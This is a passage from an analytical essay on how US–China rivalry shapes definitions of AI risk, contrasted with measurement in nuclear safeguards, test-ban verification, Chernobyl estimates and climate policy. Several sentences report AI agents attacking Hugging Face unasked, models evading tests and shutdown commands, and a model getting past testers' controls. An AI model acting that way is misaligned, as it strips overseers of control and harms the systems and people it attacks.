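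Rivalry alone doesn't explain Trump's conduct since then either. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, and his administration has held back from tougher measures against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia. A government that ranked a Chinese lead above every other risk would probably do neither. But other interests also matter, because China can restrict exports of the rare earths that American weapons need, and Nvidia favours some sales. Knowing that a country is in strategic competition therefore isn't enough to predict which of its interests will decide its policy.

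The clearest American case of rivalry shaping the definition of AI risk came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), Anthropic blocked everyone because it couldn't check its users' citizenship. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the government's security concerns as undefined and mentions a report that Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations. The company's technology was therefore a danger or an asset depending on the user's nationality. That may be sensible, because a hostile intelligence service could do real damage with such a model, but it defines the risk by who uses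 the model instead of by what the model can do.

In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) expects many disputes of this kind and argues that deciding whether an advanced system counts as a commercial product or a state security asset is itself a form of geopolitical competition. He proposes a classification but does not test it. The June order, however, moved two products from one category to the other in one evening.

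China's record is mixed as well. Framework 3.0's entry on foreign export controls is hard to explain without rivalry. Evidence better explains China's growing attention to loss of control, because TC260's warnings became more concrete as models began to evade tests and shutdown commands. China has also let regulation slow its companies, which a government that cared only about catching up would not have done. In 2023 they delayed chatbot launches for months while regulators finished their rules, according to CNA.

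### What American and Chinese documents share

If rivals choose their dangers to hurt one another, their lists should differ. Siddiqui and colleagues, who include the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, checked this in 44 documents, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. They left out international declarations in order to see what each country tells its own people. After marking 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed, they graded the overlap:

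| Overlap | Risks |
|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity |
| Weak | Privacy |

The two countries agree on some serious risks. Both countries' documents mention theft of a model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and help with biological or chemical weapons. But American documents discussed these weapons much more. A Chinese standards draft mentioned them in 2024, but a later draft dropped the reference. Worries about AI copying itself or escaping oversight were also far more common in the American documents, though the *Qiushi* essay suggests that this difference has since narrowed.

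The two countries overlapped less on remedies than on risks. Habit would produce this pattern, since officials can recognise the same fault and still assign it to different offices. But the study is weaker evidence against Dong than it first appears. It records whether each country mentions a danger, and neither loses anything by admitting that unreliable software is one. Dong is concerned with which danger each country puts first.

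The researchers gathered the documents in April 2024. Executive agencies produced 161 of the 189 American passages, and many of those came from Biden's order. The researchers graded the overlap through discussion and did not formally measure how often independent readers would agree. A repeat of the study today would probably find less overlap on bias and more on loss of control.

### The quarrel over slowing down

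In September 2026, all four explanations applied to a single dispute. On the 12th, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

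Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek an arrangement with China. He also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world.

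The two halves of the plan are partly consistent. A country that is ahead can slow down without being overtaken, and chip controls let it slow down further. Amodei would limit any slowdown by democracies to what preserves their lead. But he hoped to gain "even an extra year or two", and Sacks had put the whole American lead at six to nine months. By that estimate, the lead alone would not provide enough time. China would have to slow down as well, and it has little reason to join a slowdown whose sponsor is also trying to extend its lead.

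Chinese state media responded almost exactly as Dong would have expected. *China Daily*, which had first published Dong's essay a year earlier, called the appeals by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". Xin Qiang of Fudan University argued more carefully in Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, that Washington's preoccupation with containing China was pushing aside safety and long-term risks, and that AI governance should not lock in existing advantages.

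Trump attacked the same appeals for the opposite reason. He called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China move ahead, as KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports. A slowdown can't both secure American dominance and give China the lead, so at least one government was either wrong about its effect or describing it to suit its own audience.

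Beijing disputed the remedy more than the danger. CNA reports that on 1 September, eleven days before Amodei's essay, Wang Lihong of the Chinese internet regulator called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. The same behaviour alarmed Amodei. The New Indian Express quotes a Chinese account linked to state media as saying that the United States must show that safety rules bind its own companies before serious talks can begin. This condition is convenient for China, but it is also reasonable, and it resembles Sacks's complaint that nobody can check whether China keeps its promises.

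Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, and to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel", in a post that Townhall reproduces. This advice is hard to reconcile with his view of China. He warns in Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* that if America pauses, the Chinese "will race ahead". A company that pauses alone runs the same risk from its competitors. Sacks could answer that American companies face the same courts and customers, which China does not, but that only reduces the problem.

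### Who gains from the plan

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that included outside testing, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and continued export controls. Sacks called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Sacks had made the same charge in October 2025 during the dispute over California's SB 53, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In August 2026 he predicted "pure regulatory capture" from a proposed testing body, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

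The claim that strategic competition shapes definitions of AI risk has some merit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. By 2026, models had become far more capable and Anthropic had taken the lead. Either development would lead him to change his mind, so the change alone doesn't show which one caused it. Sacks adds that METR, the evaluator Amodei favours, has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

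Statements and acts that go against the speaker's interests are more informative. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), from the hostile Hot Air, reproduces a post in which Amodei says that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that it had stopped serving majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Both choices give up revenue or time, but a delay may also prevent an expensive accident, and refusing Chinese customers pleases Washington. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has also argued for thresholds that exempt start-ups, which a company trying to crush small competitors would be unlikely to want. Such thresholds would not help a large rival that is trying to catch up, however.

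People who want stricter rules also suspect Anthropic's motives. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe careful engineering and moderate caution can make AI safe, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's decision to build it. On this reading, self-interest leads the company to understate the danger, whereas Sacks thinks it leads the company to exaggerate it. Both critics can point to the same commercial motive, so the motive alone is weak evidence for either view.

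Domestic politics also shaped Sacks's warnings. Four days after Democrats won the midterm elections, he predicted that their AI legislation would lead to a "surveillance and censorship state". China was no longer the main threat in that argument. In a later clip, he said his biggest worry was a company training a superintelligence to feel free to reject human instructions, and he gave Anthropic as his example. He had previously called such fears of losing control overhyped. Party loyalty doesn't explain every position on AI risk, though. The Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz had been negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models.

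### How a race can loosen thresholds

Competition can also change how much risk people will accept without changing the definition. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that this is happening in military AI. They say that if officials believe the country adopting AI fastest will win, they come to see speed as a form of security and slow safety checks as a threat to it. The armed forces then install systems that have not met the usual standards. Adversaries exploit the flaws, and the country ends up weaker than if it had adopted AI more slowly.

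Engineers already have standards for equipment on which lives depend. One common scale has four levels. When needed, a safety function may fail 1% to 10% of the time at the lowest level and 0.001% to 0.01% at the highest. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies instead promise to avoid a "large-scale catastrophe" without giving a number or naming a particular use, so an inspector cannot check the promise. They also object that AI developers have given terms such as "safety case" new and looser meanings.

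Khlaaf and Myers West's most telling example partly undercuts their thesis. During the arms race with the Soviet Union, Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had helped develop the Hiroshima bomb, worked out methods for setting limits on risk. He thought technologists should estimate the risk and leave society to decide how much of it to accept. So a race does not force a country to abandon its thresholds. Khlaaf and Myers West can reply that the example supports their thesis, because the authority to decide has since passed to the companies that sell the technology.

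They argue from documents and cases, and do not measure how many military systems would have met a stricter standard without talk of a race. They also group people who warn of existential risk with those who want rapid adoption. This fit some companies in 2025, but by September 2026 several of those issuing the warnings were asking for a slowdown. Commercial rivalry provides the best support for the mechanism they propose. OpenAI and Anthropic have both let their safety commitments depend partly on what competitors do, so a rival's conduct can change how much risk a company tolerates even when the hazard is the same.

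### Motive and truth

Showing that a definition helps its author does not show that it is wrong. A fire-alarm company profits from fear of fire, and buildings still burn. The motive affects how much weight to give the company's word. In the language of probability, a warning changes the odds of danger like this:

new odds = old odds × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)

If a company would issue the warning whether or not the danger were real, the ratio is 1, and the warning neither raises nor lowers the odds of danger. Proof that the company had a selfish motive is therefore not proof of safety. Now suppose someone starts with a 10% belief in the danger, or odds of 1 to 9, and a company takes a costly step that it would take half the time if the danger were real and a tenth of the time if it were not. The ratio is 5, so the odds become 5 to 9 and the belief rises to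 about 36%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a six-week delay deserves more attention than an essay.

Evidence from people with different interests matters more than either. Hugging Face investigated the attack on its own systems, British testers reported that a Chinese model had got past their controls, and the Chinese internet regulator issued a similar warning. None of them stood to gain from a rise in Anthropic's share price. The case for Amodei's fear that capable agents may break out of their limits therefore doesn't depend on his honesty, although the case for his forecast of 6 to 12 months still does to some extent.

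His other claim, that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, has much less independent support. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when factories, energy, alliances and engineers matter too. He also asks why anyone should expect the United States to control an AI powerful enough to make those irrelevant. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that the leading countries will shape the rules and norms for the technology. That is a plausible reason to prefer a democratic lead, but it doesn't establish how large the lead must be or how much accident risk is worth accepting to keep it.

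## How far measurement settled nuclear and climate disputes

People often contrast AI with nuclear weapons and climate change, where governments had something to measure. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) wrote that nuclear weapons were a "known, quantifiable existential risk" from early in their development, and found no hard scientific evidence of a comparable danger from AI. This contrast does not by itself show that nuclear and climate governance worked because scientists could measure the harm.

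Measurement only partly settled the nuclear and climate disputes. Scientists can measure an explosion, a dose of radiation, a stock of plutonium or the carbon dioxide in the air, and governments based rules on those quantities. The measurements did not establish how much of each governments should accept. Nor can anyone work out the probability of nuclear war from past frequencies, since only one war has involved nuclear weapons. Physicists could estimate the severity of an attack far better than its probability, and expected harm depends on both.

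### Eight kilograms of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Its unit of measurement is the "significant quantity", which its safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The amount is 8 kg for plutonium. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20% uranium-235, and the amount is 25 kg of the uranium-235 alone. One significant quantity is therefore 125 kg of uranium enriched to 20% (25 ÷ 0.2), or about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%.

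Inspectors use the figure to decide how thoroughly and how often to check a site. They want to be able to conclude that nobody has removed a significant quantity during an accounting period, and to notice a sudden removal before anyone could make the material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates that making the parts would take 7 to 10 days from plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months from plutonium in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months from uranium below 20% enrichment.

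The basic check resembles a shopkeeper's stocktaking:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Plutonium doesn't evaporate, so the difference between the recorded and measured amounts should be close to zero, apart from measurement error. The dispute is about how large a discrepancy should worry an inspector.

In 1994 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, asked the IAEA to cut its figure for plutonium from 8 kg to 1 kg. Cochran and Paine (1995) set out the group's case in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*. The Nagasaki bomb used 6.1 kg of plutonium and exploded with a force of 20 kilotons (20,000 tonnes of TNT). Cochran and Paine calculated that 3 kg in the same design would still have produced about 1 kiloton, and that a more sophisticated design could do so with 1 kg.

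They gave the example of a factory that handles about 700 kg of plutonium a year. Each year 15 kg gets stuck in the machinery, where the operators can measure it only to within about 10%. After five years 75 kg has built up and the uncertainty is 7.5 kg, nearly one significant quantity. If the limit were 1 kg, the uncertainty would exceed it within the first year, reaching 1.5 kg by the end of that year, and inspectors would have to ask the factory to shut down and clean out its equipment.

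The IAEA largely conceded the physics. Its spokesman, David Kyd, said it had known for some time that its estimates were too high, but that its member states "set the benchmarks". He thought lower values could easily double the $68 million a year the agency spent on inspections. The head of safeguards, B. Pellaud, replied that the agency had reviewed the values repeatedly and found too little reason to change them after considering cost and the availability of weapons technology as well as mass. He also pointed out that inspectors have some chance of detecting the removal of any amount, so a thief who takes 7 kg, which is below the threshold, could still be caught.

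Not everyone accepted the lower figure. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at the Los Alamos laboratory, doubted that terrorists could build a bomb with so little material. The physicist Richard Garwin favoured a cut to 4 kg or somewhat less. An executive of a company that extracted plutonium from used fuel said the proposal would "drive the economics haywire" and suspected that its real purpose was to close the industry.

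The IAEA still sets its "significant quantity" of plutonium at 8 kg. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, so any change is politically charged. Anyone with the right instruments can check the mass of plutonium in a container, but the 8 kg threshold also depends on how skilled a bomb-maker governments want to guard against and how much they will spend to catch one.

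Inspectors also have to know where to look, because an accurate count of declared plutonium does not show whether a government has more that it never declared. In the 1990s the IAEA widened its methods after the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities in some states that had accepted inspections.

### A treaty with a blank space

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the yield (the energy released) of each underground weapons test. Their negotiators finished the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in about three weeks and printed it with a blank space for the limit. *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (Timerbaev, 2007) gives a Soviet negotiator's account of how the leaders filled in the number.

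A former aide to Henry Kissinger told Timerbaev a decade later that the American military had wanted a limit of 600 kilotons. Kissinger thought that too high and agreed on 200 with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. At the Moscow summit, President Richard Nixon asked for 150 instead. Leonid Brezhnev talked to two colleagues in another room and accepted. When Gromyko kept arguing for 200, one of those colleagues told him to sit down and listen. Timerbaev was not present but considers the account fairly reliable.

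Technical facts partly shaped the bargain. Both countries had largely finished developing their most powerful warheads, so they had less need for very large tests than before. The Soviet weapons agencies had first wanted an annual allowance, including one or two explosions above a megaton (1,000 kilotons). The negotiators dropped this partly because checking it would have required stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept. But no measurement showed that tests became intolerable somewhere between 150 and 200 kilotons.

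Yield measurements also couldn't show what an explosion was for. The Soviet Union carried out 124 nuclear explosions for civilian projects such as storing gas underground and digging canals. Because a civilian explosion can't be distinguished from a weapons test, a second treaty in 1976 applied the 150-kiloton limit to individual civilian explosions too.

### Did the Soviet Union cheat?

Once the leaders had agreed on a number, their governments had to estimate yields from thousands of kilometres away. Seismologists do this by measuring the magnitude of the shock and applying a formula:

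magnitude = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the rock. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment explained in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that hot rock beneath the Nevada test site absorbs much of an explosion's seismic energy, while the cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it strongly. An explosion of the same size therefore looks larger in Kazakhstan.

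The difference is big enough to make a legal test look like a violation. In formulas that seismologists have fitted to past explosions, *a* is about 4.45 and *b* about 0.75 for the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, compared with 3.92 and 0.81 for Nevada. A 150-kiloton explosion at the Soviet site has a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula without correction would estimate about 470 kilotons. Subtracting 0.2 from the magnitude to allow for the rock would still give about 260. American agencies did make a correction, and much of the argument was therefore about its size.

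Political opponents interpreted the results differently. In March 1984, the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* treated Soviet violations as established, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* called the evidence "shaky at best". In 1987, the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". Evernden and Marsh (1987) replied in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* that a failure to account properly for geology had led to false accusations of cheating.

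The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central yield estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed it. Random measurement error could produce these results even if both countries complied. If a country set off 20 explosions of exactly 150 kilotons, about 10 of the estimates would fall above the limit and 10 below.

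American yield estimates were usually said to be accurate to a factor of two. An explosion estimated at 150 kilotons would then have a true yield between 75 and 300 kilotons in 95 cases out of 100. Combining three independent methods could reduce the factor to 1.5, for a range of 100 to 225 kilotons. But averaging reduces only random errors. If every method relied on the same wrong assumption about the rock, all the estimates would be wrong in the same direction.

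The best remedy was to calibrate the Soviet site with explosions of known yield. But the treaty provided for an exchange of calibration data only after ratification, and the US Senate had withheld its consent partly because the yields were too uncertain. Experts also doubted the value of Soviet data that nobody could check independently.

Measurement eventually settled most of this dispute, once each government let the other's scientists in. The two countries carried out joint experiments in 1988, and George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on 1 June 1990, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, credits the experiments with the treaty's ratification that December. Better relations between the two countries had made the experiments possible.

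### What counts as zero

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits any nuclear explosion, which avoids bargaining over a limit in kilotons. But the arms-control expert Jeffrey Lewis said in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) that the treaty "does not define what an explosion is".

The United States interprets the ban as "zero yield", which forbids any self-sustaining chain reaction. In a subcritical experiment, each round of splitting atoms causes a smaller round, and the reaction dies out. American scientists do these experiments underground and don't count them as nuclear tests. In a supercritical experiment, the reaction grows, though it may still release less energy than a kilogram of TNT. Lewis said China and Russia may think the treaty permits small chain reactions.

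No seismic network can enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests. Rob Floyd, who heads the treaty's monitoring organisation, put the detection threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima explosion, in Hansler and Atwood (2026), *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*. In 1988, the Office of Technology Assessment argued that a complete ban could still be worth having if its benefits outweighed the significance of any small tests that went undetected, and that deciding this required a value judgement.

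The problem became urgent on 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly tested a nuclear device on 22 June 2020. He said China had prepared tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He also accused it of "decoupling", or setting off a device in a large cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. China's foreign ministry called the claims "outright lies" and accused Washington of inventing an excuse to resume its own tests.

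Floyd said his network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, then said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event near the Chinese test site and that it did not fit an earthquake or a mining blast. The monitoring organisation answered that the data were insufficient to confirm a test, according to Gamereactor's *US alleges China conducted covert nuclear test in 2020*.

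The signal is hard to interpret because its strength depends on the explosion's surroundings as well as its size. In the formula for hard rock, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to only about 5 tonnes of TNT. But a large enough cavity can weaken the signal by a factor of about 70, so nearly 400 tonnes could produce the same reading. Both figures are rough because the formula comes from much larger explosions. *US says it conducted experiment* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the type of test that China allegedly hid.

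Better data might establish whether there was an explosion in 2020. A nuclear explosion of several hundred tonnes would break the treaty on almost any reading, but a release of a few kilograms would break it only on the stricter reading. This matters in practice because Trump has called for American tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, and what he considers equal depends partly on what he thinks they are doing.

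The treaty has procedures for resolving such suspicions, but governments can't use them until it enters into force. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), published for the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, reports 179 ratifications. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Russian officials blame the United States for the delay.

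### How many people Chernobyl killed

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months. Estimates of the eventual death toll range from about 4,000 to many tens of thousands, even though scientists have studied radiation for more than a century.

Radiation dose is measurable, usually in sieverts, which adjust the energy the body absorbs for the damage it is likely to do. Large doses cause cancer often enough for researchers to count the extra cases, but the extra cases are hard to detect when very small doses are spread over very many people. Regulators commonly assume that the chance of fatal cancer is roughly 5% per sievert and falls in proportion to the dose, so that even a very small dose carries some risk.

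Suppose 500 million Europeans each received an extra half a thousandth of a sievert, which is less than most people receive from natural sources in a year. The calculation is:

500,000,000 × 0.0005 × 0.05 = 12,500 deaths

If doses that small do no harm, the number of extra cancer deaths is zero, not 12,500. Counting deaths can't show which estimate is right, because about 100 million of the people exposed will die of cancer anyway, and 12,500 more would be too few to detect.

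Published estimates of deaths from the Chernobyl accident differ partly because they cover different populations. In 2005 a group of UN agencies and governments predicted up to 4,000 deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people. A World Health Organization report the following year raised the total to about 9,000 by including several million residents of less contaminated areas. A study led by the organization's cancer agency covered most of Europe up to 2065 and estimated 16,000 deaths, with a plausible range of 6,700 to 38,000. Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, commissioned by a Green member of the European Parliament, estimated 30,000 to 60,000 deaths worldwide. Greenpeace used Belarusian cancer statistics to reach about 93,000.

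The UN's scientific committee on radiation has declined to predict the total number of health effects among people who received low doses, because it considers the uncertainty unacceptable. This is scientifically defensible, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to build another reactor.

Governments went on setting reactor standards without agreeing on the number of dead. The American, French and British governments accept different risks, even though their engineers understand the same physics. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American operators must keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year. France's threshold is 1 in 100,000. In a fleet of 100 reactors that only just met these standards, the American figure would allow one damaged core per century on average, and the French figure one per thousand years.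 British regulators rely less on numbers and ask operators to reduce risk until further reduction would cost far more than it was worth.

### What "dangerous" means in the climate convention

Climate policy depends on three measurable quantities: the greenhouse gases people emit, the concentration of those gases in the air, and the average temperature at the earth's surface. The concentration of carbon dioxide has risen from about 280 parts per million before industrialisation to more than 420. The link between emissions and temperature is fairly well known. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, estimates that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted warms the planet by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63. People now emit roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, enough to add nearly 0.02°C.

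Emissions are the least directly measured of the three. Governments mostly calculate them by multiplying an activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, by a standard factor. This works well for fuel but badly for leaks. In 2018 a team led by Ramón Alvarez found that methane emissions from the American oil and gas industry were about 60% higher than the official inventory estimate.

In the UN climate convention of 1992, governments promised to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. They wrote that ecosystems should have time to adapt, food production should not be threatened, and economic development should continue, but they did not specify a concentration or a temperature. The IPCC said in 2001 that science can inform the decision about what is dangerous, but that the decision is a value judgement to be made through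 a political process.

That process took more than twenty years. The European Union adopted a limit of 2°C in 1996, and the convention's members accepted it in 2010. Small island states argued for 1.5°C because at 2°C some of them could become uninhabitable. Governments combined the two limits in Paris in 2015, promising to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

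Research helped governments see what was involved in choosing between limiting warming to 1.5°C and 2°C. The IPCC estimated that 70% to 90% of tropical coral reefs would decline at 1.5°C and more than 99% at 2°C. People who accept both estimates can still disagree about how much others should pay to save the remaining reefs. The government of a low-lying island and a government that depends on oil revenue can accept the same temperature measurements and reach opposite conclusions.

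Even the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C temperature limit needed further definition. The World Meteorological Organization put the average for 2024 at about 1.55°C above the pre-industrial level, but this did not breach the Paris goal, because scientists understand it as a limit on the long-term average.

### One tonne of methane

To set a single target for all greenhouse gases, governments have to convert them into a common unit. The usual method compares how much heat a tonne of each gas traps over a chosen period:

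warming potential = heat trapped by 1 tonne of the gas ÷ heat trapped by 1 tonne of carbon dioxide

A tonne of methane traps far more heat than a tonne of carbon dioxide while it lasts, but methane breaks down after about 12 years on average. About 19% of the tonne remains after 20 years and almost none after 100, whereas much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. The comparison between the two gases therefore depends on the period chosen. In the IPCC's latest assessment, a tonne of methane from fossil fuels counts as 82.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years but 29.8 tonnes over 100 years.

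Now suppose an energy company can afford either to stop a leak of one tonne of methane or to avoid 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide:

| Period | Value of stopping the leak | Value of the alternative | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 82.5 tonnes | 50 tonnes | Stop the leak |
| 100 years | 29.8 tonnes | 50 tonnes | Avoid the carbon dioxide |

Both rows are accurate, but they cover different periods. The first, which covers 20 years, suits someone who wants to slow warming soon, perhaps because they fear that ice sheets will pass a point of no return. The second, which covers 100 years, gives more weight to people alive a century from now. Governments use the 100-year period when they report to the UN, while New York State's 2019 climate law uses the 20-year period. A country with many cattle looks much worse by New York's method.

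### The price of a tonne of carbon

Since 2010, American governments have put a price on climate damage using the social cost of carbon, the estimated harm in dollars from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The higher the figure, the easier it is to justify a strict rule on power stations or cars.

Most of the harm will happen far in the future, so economists have to decide how much a future dollar is worth today. They do this with a discount rate. Damage of $100 a century from now is worth $13.80 today at a rate of 2%, $5.20 at 3%, and only 12 cents at 7%. They also have to decide whether to count damage in other countries. Each administration made its own choices:

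| Administration | Central value per tonne emitted in 2020 | Whose losses | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama (final figures) | About $50 | The world's | 3% |
| Trump, first term | About $1 to $7 | Mainly the United States' | 7% to 3% |
| Biden, 2021 | $51 | The world's | 3% |
| Biden, 2023 | $190 | The world's | 2% |
| Trump, second term | None, unless a law requires one | Not applicable | Not applicable |

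Part of the rise in the social cost of carbon to $190 a ton came from newer research on the climate and on damage. But the fall from about $50 to $7 or less came mainly from Trump's officials deciding to stop counting most foreign losses and to add a higher discount rate of 7%, rather than from new evidence. Both choices have respectable arguments behind them, since American taxpayers bear the cost of American rules and 7% was a long-standing estimate of the return on private investment. The main objection to leaving out foreign losses is that other countries could use the same reasoning to ignore the harm they do to the United States.

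In 2025 Trump disbanded the group of officials who produced the estimates, and the White House told agencies to avoid using a figure except where the law required it. As a result, agencies put no price on climate damage in many decisions.

In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and this "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for limits on vehicle emissions. The EPA repealed it in February 2026, although the concentration of carbon dioxide had risen since 2009. An earlier draft of the repeal had questioned the science, but the final decision relied mainly on the argument that the Clean Air Act does not authorise the agency to regulate vehicles because of global climate change. Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in court.

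### The nuclear analogy for AI

Nuclear and climate negotiators had a physical quantity to measure, which AI negotiators mostly lack. A kilogram of plutonium has the same mass in any country, and a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted. Both obey conservation laws, so an inspector can compare what went into a factory with what came out. A trained AI model is a file that can be copied without removing the original, so stocktaking would show no loss. Computing power can be counted, and several laws use it as a proxy, but its link to harm is less direct than plutonium's link to a bomb.

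Afina and Lewis base much of their case against nuclear-style governance on this difference. Bomb materials leave "unique, measurable signatures", and inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without these materials, so controlling them is a way to control the weapons. AI is mainly software with many ordinary uses, and open models make it even harder to contain. Afina and Lewis would rather borrow from medicine regulation or the IPCC. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, adds that nuclear arsenals belong to a few states, are kept in known places and are controlled through chains of command, which is not true of most AI risk.

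These are good objections to copying the IAEA, though Yang overstates how orderly the nuclear world is. Missile submarines, for example, are valuable because nobody else knows where they are.

Defenders of the nuclear analogy often claim less than its critics assume. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and she argues that many of them don't depend on the two technologies being alike. Deterrence theory gives researchers precise terms for describing rivalry between states. Failed nuclear policies serve as warnings. Bold proposals from the 1940s, such as international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities, make it easier to discuss equally bold ones for AI. Hatz also considers it useful to discover that a policy that worked for uranium would fail for software.

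Her argument is persuasive about research but less so about policy. She selected works that engaged closely with nuclear history and made recommendations for AI, so writers who thought the comparison pointless were unlikely to be included. If both a successful comparison and a failed one count as useful, it is hard to imagine what result would show that the analogy is useless.

Some of the works she reviews do claim a closer likeness. Mauricio Baker argued in 2023 that governments could make AI agreements no harder to check than nuclear agreements they have already managed to check, if they focus on the specialised chips used for training and develop inspection methods early. Girish Sastry and colleagues see chips as the nearest equivalent to uranium, but warn that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive. They add that publishing a finished model has no direct nuclear parallel,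 since anyone can then use it without repeating the costly training.

Critics in the same literature say that Hiroshima created a consensus about the bomb that governments lack about AI. But the United States presented the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, and it failed. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz discusses, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They think the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and saw an advantage in limiting how many states had them.

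The Soviet government knew that atomic bombs destroyed cities, so more accurate measurements of the damage would not have changed its answer. Eighty years later, Chinese state media raised a similar objection to Amodei's proposed slowdown, writing that the leading country was offering rules that would keep it in the lead.

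## What can be measured about AI risk

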